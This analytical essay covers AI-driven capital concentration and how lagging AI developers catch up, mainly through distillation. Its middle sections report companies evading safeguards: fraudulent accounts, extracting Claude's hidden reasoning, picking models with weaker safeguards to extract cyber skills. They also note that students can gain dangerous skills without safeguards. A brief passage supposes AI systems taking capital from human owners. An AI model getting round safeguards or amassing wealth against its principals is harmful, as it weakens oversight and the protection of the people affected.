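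Wealth clearly helps a company adopt AI early. The evidence that early adoption widens its lead is weaker, and much of it dates from when companies had to compete for scarce specialists. Yu and colleagues found higher profit margins at companies that had integrated AI deeply, after a dip at intermediate levels of adoption, but no difference in revenue per employee. For the economy as a whole, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes AI's early effects as modest compared with those in experiments, because companies still have to retrain staff and change how they work.

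### Why accumulating capital has limited itself

An investor can gain from AI without managing a company that uses it. But investors as a group have always faced a limit on what they could earn by accumulating more capital. For example, a delivery company with ten drivers gets a lot of use out of its tenth van and almost none out of its eleventh. To use more vans, it has to hire drivers away from other companies. As delivery companies all buy more vans, drivers' wages rise and the return on vans falls.

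How strongly this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between capital and labour and again written σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, companies use about σ percent more capital per worker. When σ is constant, the division of income follows a simple rule:

capital income ÷ labour income = A × (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

K is capital, L is labour and A is a constant. If σ is below one, the exponent is negative and more capital per worker reduces capital's share of income. If σ is above one, the share rises towards 100 percent as capital accumulates.

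Suppose capital earns a third of all income, and the amount of capital per worker then rises tenfold while technology stays the same:

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's new share of income | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| Total income from capital, compared with before | 0.2 times | 2.2 times | 5.4 times |
| Wages, compared with before | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Capital's share after a hundredfold rise | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |

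In the first column, the owners have ten times as much capital but together earn a fifth of what they used to. An individual owner can still get richer by saving more, but at the expense of other owners. In the last column, the owners' income grows more than fivefold. Wages also rise, so workers can become better off even as their share of total income shrinks. Workers can't count on this rise if a machine can do everything they do, because no employer would then pay a worker more than the machine costs.

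According to Trammell and Patel, capital's share of income in developed countries has historically ranged between 20 and 40 percent. They attribute this stability to technology that mostly saved labour, which let each worker use more capital and kept the two roughly in balance. A review they cite of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports the view that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

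The French economist Thomas Piketty held the opposite view in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He argued that σ had long been above one, so the savings of the rich had tended to increase inequality for centuries, except when wars and other shocks intervened. In the middle of the twentieth century, when Britain and France had unusually little capital, capital's share dipped there, whereas a low σ would have made it rise. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital heavily in those years, and that the pattern reverses if housing is left out and depreciation is counted properly. They concede that capital's share has recently reached 44 percent in American business outside farming.

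They think Piketty will be right about the future. A company with self-driving vans needs no drivers, so it can keep adding vans without bidding up wages. If robots could also build and repair the vans and run the company, shortages of workers would no longer hold down the return on capital, and capital's share of income would approach 100 percent.

### How that would concentrate wealth

The effect on inequality depends on who owns the capital at the start. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital, and everybody's capital earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini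 coefficient of 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Americans with little wealth also hold much of it in houses, which should benefit far less from AI than company shares. Houses make up about half of what the poorer half of the population owns, and a modest house does nothing to help produce chips or robots. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares and the next 9 percent own 39 percent, while the poorer half own 1 percent.

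The gap would then widen if the rich kept saving a larger part of their income than other people, as they have in the past, or earned higher returns. Trammell and Patel expect higher returns because many of the fastest-growing companies are private, and ordinary savers cannot buy their shares. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. One cause is that more of a company's value now lies in technology it wants to keep secret. Small investors can't judge what that technology is worth, while a large fund can pay experts to examine it.

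AI companies fit this description well. Anthropic, for example, grew very large on private money before it filed to sell shares to the public. Small savers had some indirect access to such companies through shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. AI might also make it cheaper to pool small savings or value a private company, which could shrink the difference in returns.

Small differences in annual returns compound into large differences in wealth. Suppose a wealthy family earns 10 percent a year and an ordinary saver earns 7 percent, and both reinvest everything. After 30 years, each dollar the family started with has become $17.45, and each of the saver's has become $7.61. The ratio between their fortunes has grown by a factor of about 2.3, so a family that began ten times as rich is now 23 times as rich. Spending part of the return has the same effect as earning a lower one. A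 saver who earned 10 percent but spent three tenths of that return each year would also end up with $7.61 per starting dollar.

Automation could make this happen much faster. If returns rose fivefold, to 50 and 35 percent, the ratio would grow by the same factor of 2.3 in less than eight years.

Incomes would diverge between countries for a related reason. Over the past 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers who could quickly become more productive with imported equipment and methods. Once machines replaced workers, a large workforce would no longer attract investment, and countries' relative incomes would roughly follow the capital they started with. Natural resources would help a few countries, such as the Gulf states where American firms are building data centres. But resources account for only about 5 percent of world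 income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy taxes on capital, the people who are richest at the time of the transition, and later their heirs, would end up owning almost everything. Within that group, the owners would be those who save the most and invest for the very long run. The conclusion follows if there is full automation, secure property and weak redistribution, but the argument does not establish that all three will occur together.

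### Whether today's fortunes could become permanent

Fortunes have rarely lasted for many centuries. One reason is that people have been the most productive resource, and no owner can decide what the next generation will know, want or invent. But an owner of machines can keep both the machines and whatever they produce. Someone who owned 1 percent of an automated economy and reinvested all the income would still own at least 1 percent centuries later, while people who spent more of their income would slowly lose their share.

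Automation could make existing inequality permanent, according to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge that the blogger Scott Alexander summarises and answers in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If AI did all the work, including starting companies, poor people could no longer get rich by working. Everyone would have equally good investment advice and earn the same return, so the distribution of wealth would stay the same. Trammell and Patel instead expect inequality to grow because they think saving rates and returns will keep differing.

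Money would also become more powerful. Today, a rich investor cannot simply buy the best ideas. The Wright brothers, for example, paid for their aeroplane with the profits of a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley's far better-funded project into the air. But an investor with an AI system as good as the best researcher could run as many copies of it as the available chips allowed, so talent would do much less to help a newcomer compete with a rich investor.

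The essay's other concern is workers' political power. To be rich and powerful, a modern state needs educated and fairly free workers, who have used their importance to demand the vote and a share of the wealth. A state whose income and army depended on machines would have less reason to listen to workers.

### What could break the pattern

Some work may remain human however capable machines become. If people want a human nurse or a live singer, they may spend more of their growing income on those services as manufactured goods get cheaper, and labour's share could hold steady or even rise. Trammell and Patel answer that labour's share would still fall, even if machines didn't take over every job, as long as each human service had an automated alternative that customers liked about as much. Nobody knows whether customers will like the alternatives that much. Trammell suggests that a steady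 supply of new goods that need human labour might slow the decline, though he doubts it would do so forever.

The most valuable assets may also change. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowning aristocrats held much of Europe's capital and controlled its politics. Over the next century or two, they lost their dominance to people who owned factories, mines and railways, many of whom had started small and reinvested their profits. An investor today who buys a little of every listed company would miss similar start-ups until they went public. Alexander points out that IBM did not win the computer revolution, and that even Nvidia's chip design is intellectual work that a sufficiently capable AI could do.

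This is a good reply to the idea that today's rich will automatically stay rich. It is less reassuring about inequality itself, because the new fortunes could be just as concentrated as the old ones. The aristocrats also lost out partly because talented outsiders rose, which might not happen again once AI does the inventing and managing.

Ownership is worth something only while courts, police and armies enforce it. A government, or whoever controls its automated forces, could take investors' shares. AI systems might also gain wealth themselves. A reader commenting on *Capital in the 22nd Century* predicts that humanity's share of capital will fall to almost nothing, because AI systems will understand new kinds of assets better than the people who nominally own them. This could happen without theft if human investors kept choosing slightly worse assets than the AI systems did. It should not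 happen if the AI systems managing people's money reliably served their clients, because those systems would know as much as anyone else in the market.

Even without such upheavals, families divide their fortunes. If a billionaire has four children and each of them has four more, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the original sum. Alexander doubts this would matter much when returns are very high. At 50 percent a year, each sixteenth would grow back to the original amount in about seven years.

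### Taxing capital and sharing its ownership

Alexander thinks government action is fairly likely to end the pattern, because voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of economic growth may not tolerate rich people who contribute nothing. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier in one respect, because a government would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work. They favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They accept that this would slow growth, since growth would depend on how much people reinvested.

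Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves existing factories in place but puts all new investment in the other country. At a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country takes more than eight years to have twice as much capital as the other. At a return of 100 percent, it has three times as much after one year. Trammell and Patel therefore think a lasting tax would need agreement between countries, at a time when a country could gain the most by breaking it.

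Land cannot move abroad, so economists have long liked the idea of taxing it. But a tax on land and other natural resources cannot raise more than those resources earn, which is currently about 5 percent of all income.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of distributing whatever money a government raises once AI can do all human work. They rank most of the proposals by how much control citizens would get over the capital itself:

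| Proposal | What citizens receive | How they control the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Only by voting for those who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | Through the state, which owns shares |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | By voting as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares, and a device that can shut down particular machines | Directly, much as workers do when they strike |

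The case for giving people capital is that a government could stop paying a basic income once it no longer needed its citizens' work. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since every rich country already supports large numbers of people who do not work, including the elderly and the disabled. Trammell and Ho offer the kill switch mainly to show how far the idea of control could go, and they acknowledge that fitting such devices to essential equipment is dangerous.

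A government could also hand out cash and let people choose whether to buy shares, but some would save too little, and widespread ownership may protect everyone from domination by a few very rich people. A large public fund might also gain access to private investments closed to small savers, which would remove one of the reasons Trammell and Patel give for rising inequality.

### Why copying a model does not share out the wealth

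Followers can copy an AI developer's methods without gaining any of the chips, electricity and land needed to use them. Suppose a developer charges twice what its compute costs, as Anthropic recently did. If a rival copied its model exactly and competition pushed the price down to the cost of the compute, the price would halve and the developer would lose its profit. If customers then bought three times as many answers, their total spending would rise by 50 percent. The owners of data centres and power stations would receive all of that spending, three times what they got before.

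Customers would gain a great deal from the lower price, just as traders gained from the railways. But if companies could not build data centres fast enough to meet the extra demand, the owners of existing ones could raise their prices and capture some of that gain.

Chips are a less secure store of wealth than land because they lose about 30 percent of their value each year. An owner who stopped investing would have only about a third of the original value left after three years. People who already have money can most easily keep replacing their chips, but they will earn high returns only while chips remain scarce.

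A hospital in a poor country can download an open-weight model for free, but if it has no chips of its own, it must pay the owner of a data centre, perhaps a foreign one, for every answer. Ownership can also spread while the technology stays secret. If a country's sovereign wealth fund bought shares in the leading developer, its citizens would receive part of the profits.

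## How techniques reach followers

A developer behind the frontier rarely has to rediscover everything the leader knows. It can read published research, rebuild a method that someone else has shown to work, hire people who have used it, train on the outputs of the leader's models, download a finished model, or steal one.

Followers need help because they have much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether developers with a tenth of the leader's compute can compensate by using it more efficiently. Ho argues that a technique narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new method doubles the effective compute of both, the leader still has ten times as much.

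### Published research

Followers can get an idea from a paper, and sometimes the code and data. They must still supply the chips to use it and the engineers to make it work in a large model. Leaders slow the spread of ideas through papers by publishing less, as OpenAI did between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Leaders also read their rivals' papers. DeepSeek published MLA, a design that reduces the memory needed to run a model, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and any richer company can use both. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites an analysis of a sample of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. American companies therefore have plenty of Chinese research to learn from.

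A follower could instead try to invent better methods than the leader's, which Ho considers its only real chance of overtaking the leader. Scarce compute pushes a company towards risky, efficient designs, while a leader loses more money if an unusual design fails in a huge training run. But leaders can run more experiments, and Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), scaling laws and reasoning models. Ho therefore expects leaders to keep inventing at least as fast as followers.

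### Rebuilding a method that works

In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier programs had. Within about seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing it with its own program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the general design of AlphaFold 2 but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the team published its paper on RoseTTAFold.

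RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on a measure of how closely its predicted shapes matched the real ones, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. Ho roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute. The academics had recovered most of the capability from an outline of the method and the knowledge that it could work, but they had not caught up with DeepMind.

Reasoning models spread faster. Several developers had their own within months of o1-preview's release in September 2024. Ho reports hearsay that Anthropic rebuilt the method in only about two weeks. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of a very speculative figure for o1.

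The o1 case probably makes imitation look faster than it was. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research by mid-2024 on letting models compute for longer before answering, so o1's imitators already had work to build on. OpenAI had also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. DeepSeek may also have had data from OpenAI to work with. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface.

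Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it. Ho assumes this takes three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. Followers usually have to run their own experiments too. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so seeing what the leaders have built has not freed them from doing their own research.

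### People who change employers

A researcher who changes employers brings knowledge that companies rarely publish, such as which promising ideas failed. The new employer must supply the compute and colleagues needed to use it.

Leaders can outbid followers for researchers, which slows this route. Ho estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. The difference is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but others leave universities for the richest laboratories. Many of those laboratories are close together in the San Francisco Bay Area, where their researchers can also learn from one another.

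### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original form of distillation in 2015. A "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a teacher might give Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 7 percent. The student learns both the answer and which wrong answers are plausible.

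Companies that sell access to a model do not normally reveal these probabilities, so an outside developer works with the teacher's text. The developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the poor answers, and trains the student to predict the rest token by token. The teacher can also write practice problems or grade the student's attempts. In the Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes most of this work as fairly mundane, with developers using a strong model to clean and improve data they already have.

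A developer pays for each answer once and can train on it many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They used another OpenAI model to translate the answers, producing 10,750 examples in two languages, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

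The teacher's written reasoning is more valuable than its final answers because it shows the student how to get from the question to the answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 with one trained on summaries of that reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the first scored 80.4 percent and the second 71.8 percent. The student trained on summaries failed about 44 percent more often but still solved most of the problems.

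The follower needs a reasonably good student model to start with, the compute to train it, and skill in choosing data. Lambert notes that some teacher models unexpectedly make a student worse. The follower must also do its own reinforcement learning, because in that stage a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's attempts cannot replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

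### How much a small student learns

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. Ho compares their scores on AIME (a difficult mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
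| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student uses about a fifth as many parameters per token as R1. It kept 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 percent on AIME and GPQA, so a developer who tested only on MATH would overestimate how much of R1's ability a small student had learned. The smallest student's GPQA score also overstates its ability, because guessing alone would earn 25 percent.

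Single scores on AIME are also unreliable, because each year's competition has only 30 questions. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested the same students repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. The 1.5B student's score on the 2024 competition ranged from 18.3 to 36.7 percent, and the 7B student's from 41.7 to 61.7 percent. With one seed, the 14B student beat the 32B one. The decline from the largest students to the smallest is too big for chance to explain, but chance could explain small differences between neighbouring sizes.

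### How much compute distillation saves

A developer can estimate how much compute the technique saves by working out how much more an ordinary model would have needed to match the student. For the R1 students, Ho found that an ordinary model would have needed several times as much compute to match them on GPQA and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. A gap this large suggests that neither test is a good guide to a model's general ability.

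Broader comparisons give smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model from an American research institute, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of the same size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so this implies a sixfold saving. But distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation contributed in this case.

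Ho's other evidence comes from the "mini" models that OpenAI distils from its larger ones. The mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters, judging by their speed. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. However, the mini models do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. A smaller model also saves compute in a different way from a shorter training run.

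Ho concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold. In the lag formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is 13 months behind. A threefold saving would cut that to about seven months and a fivefold saving to about four. Even a tenfold saving would leave some lag, because the follower cannot collect the teacher model's answers until that model is available, and then needs time to train on them.

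### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

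Lambert thought the effect varied greatly between the three companies. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. The other two companies' exchanges, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to these developers' success.

The campaigns then grew. In a June letter to two senators, which eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to people linked to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers. It gave totals for five of them over periods of very different lengths, so daily averages make a fairer comparison:

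| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek was now collecting several times as much each day as it had in the entire campaign that Lambert dismissed. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as he assumed, they contained 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training.

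In the same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". They also called DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from American models.

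The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. The scale shows that developers valued the data highly, but not how much of their models' ability came from it. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out months after the first versions of R1 and V3, so they could have helped only with later updates.

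### How China and its developers replied

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had earlier denied similar accusations and said Beijing took intellectual property seriously, TechRadar reports.

Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. American officials raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu in July. A US official later told Reuters that the Chinese side had defended distillation as a standard technique, said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, and made no firm commitments. Distillation itself is legal and common elsewhere. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that government documents encourage distillation but don't tell companies to use American models.

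A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, according to AsiaOne. They called distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The two insiders' view fits the technical evidence better. Followers need strong reinforcement learning of their own, and DeepSeek's design changes saved compute that training on Claude's answers would not have saved. But the insiders may have wanted to understate the role of distillation, and Anthropic has reasons to overstate it, because it competes with these companies and favours restrictions on chip sales to China. Training the same Chinese model with and without the American data would settle the matter, but nobody has published such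 a test.

### What slows distillation

Developers can make it harder for followers to learn from a model by hiding its reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Lambert thinks this is why Google soon stopped showing Gemini's reasoning in full. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, but some customers found ways to make Claude reveal it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a countermeasure that prevents users from altering the earlier parts of a conversation that contains encrypted reasoning. Some legitimate software also alters conversations, so its developers have to adapt it.

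These and other defences have cut the data that distillers get by 90 to 99 percent, according to early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). A determined follower might still get a useful amount. One percent of 1.5 trillion tokens is 15 billion, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to teach R1's student models.

许 reports that Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing this traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. A seller that doesn't refuse it keeps the income, so followers can look for a less careful seller. Zhipu first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, it turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic's defences therefore protect its own models much better than they prevent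 the spread of a capability that several companies sell.

White House official Michael Kratsios has argued that models built by distillation may not keep up as companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he and the security agencies are right, and the other American companies adopt similar defences, Chinese developers should fall further behind in 2027.

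### Downloadable weights

An open-weight release gives users the complete model, so they need only the chips to run it. The weights do not reveal the training data or methods, so a developer who wants to build the next model still has to work those out. However, anyone who holds the weights can distil the model in the original sense, by training another model on its full token probabilities.

The supply of open models depends on what companies choose to release, and their policies change. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but the company later moved towards keeping its best models closed. Baidu moved from closed to open models in 2025 and gave DeepSeek's success as one reason. Alibaba releases many models openly but keeps its strongest ones private.

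Open weights also help companies that are ahead. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. By Ho's test, this makes open weights less useful for closing the gap at the frontier. The routes can also be combined, which matters more for containment. If Moonshot distils part of Claude's ability into Kimi and publishes the weights, people who never had access to Claude can download that ability.

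### Theft

Someone who stole a leader's model weights would have the full capability at once, without having to train a student model or accept a weaker copy. They would still need chips and software to run the model. Stolen code or research notes reveal less, and the thief still has to train a model. Security measures and the threat of prosecution slow both kinds of theft.

The public record contains far less about theft than about distillation. In 2024 American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. A successful theft might never become public, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that theft is rare. Theft helps followers much more than leaders, because a leader has little to gain from stealing a weaker model.

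### Whether copying can close a tenfold gap

Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the leader's compute probably cannot make up the whole difference. Published papers, replicated methods and staff moves benefit both leaders and followers. He cites an economics finding that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. This effect is sizeable but looks far too small to offset a tenfold compute gap, and market value is a poor proxy for compute. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, and he guesses that it shrinks the gap severalfold without closing it.

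He admits the evidence is patchy, and it could overstate or understate the saving. His examples measure different things, and the data Chinese developers collected in the summer of 2026 far exceeded the 100 billion tokens he had in mind for MiniMax. On the other hand, a student model that does well on a few popular benchmarks may be much weaker elsewhere, which would make the true saving smaller.

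Leaders could also keep their best models private or sell them only to chosen customers. Followers could then learn only from the models that leaders do release. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricting access means giving up sales, and it protects a leader only while no rival offers an equally good model to distil.

Lambert's account weakens one part of the argument, that learning from a stronger model can only help a follower catch up. At one point Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was better than its largest, Opus, and he thinks good distillation from Opus was a large part of the reason. A follower can also learn mathematics from one American model and coding from another. To overtake them, it would still have to add something of its own, but it could start from a higher level than any single teacher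 model.

I would put more weight on Ho's conclusion about the frontier than on any particular figure for the saving.

 

His test concerns relative position, however. If a paper helps both sides equally, the leader stays ahead, but the follower can still do something new. The saving is also largest for narrow skills, where Ho found that student models needed a small fraction of the usual compute. A group that wants one dangerous skill doesn't need to match the leader at everything else. Anthropic's experiments suggest that it might not even have to train on the teacher's answers about that skill. Student models that learned general reasoning from a frontier model became more useful for dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, although their training data contained little about either, and they did not inherit the teacher's safeguards.

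## How far behind followers are

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better. Until then, American officials had been reassured by estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Those estimates could still be right, because a model can match the frontier on one test and be six months behind it on another.

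### Looking back and looking forward

Researchers measure a follower's lag by counting the months between when the frontier first reached a score and when the follower matched it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), applies this method to Kimi K3 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier, so it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

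Estimating when followers will match today's best model requires a forecast. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without offering it to the general public. scaling01 estimated its score at 161, compared with a preliminary 155.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and at that pace the company would need almost five more months to catch up. Mythos Preview had already been out for more than three months, so the total lag would be about eight months. scaling01's fitted trend gives a lag of 8.6 months for Moonshot and 11 months for Chinese developers as a group (90 percent range of 8.7 to 14.4).

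The forecast is about twice the measured lag, partly because Mythos Preview was such a large jump. The measured lag is backward-looking, so it doesn't reflect such a jump until followers get close to the new level. Even if Mythos Preview had scored 180, the measured lag for Kimi K3 would still have been 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The measured lag also depends on which release date counts. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind the closed model it matched, while EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives 93 days. Moonshot opened the model to users in October and published its weights in November, which may explain the difference. The later date matters more for containment, because nobody can withdraw published weights.

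### The main estimates

Epoch AI and two government bodies have published most of the careful estimates of the gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results up to July 2026. Epoch AI has its own cyber index and lists the latest figure in *Open-weight models*.

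| Source | Comparison | Period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | From 2023 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 |
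| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Most of these lags are well below the 13 months that the lag formula gives for a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget. This fits the evidence that followers make up part of the difference by copying.

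The rise from 3.5 to four months is too small to show that open models are falling further behind. The 90 percent interval for the earlier figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates. For the later figure, it took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better than that model. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores. An open model counted as caught up if it scored higher than the frontier in at least 5 percent of those recalculations.

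That rule favors followers, because a model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. Open models were eight points behind on average, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11, and Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, eight points takes a little over six months, which supports the longer figure.

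The scores also change as Epoch AI adds tests and refits the index. OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in October 2025 but less than three points below by May 2026, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records another change of method on 4 November 2026, so later scores may not be comparable with those from October or May.

Chinese models were seven months behind and open models only 3.5, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights. One reason for the difference is that Meta's Llama models are open but American. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so for a while open models had no lag. Epoch AI also used a stricter rule for the Chinese comparison, counting two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other. The maximum Chinese lag of 14 months dates from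 May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

CAISI scored models using item response theory, a method from school testing that works much like Ho and colleagues' capability scale. An extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same week, scored 1,260. That gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times as high, so it should solve more than 90% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

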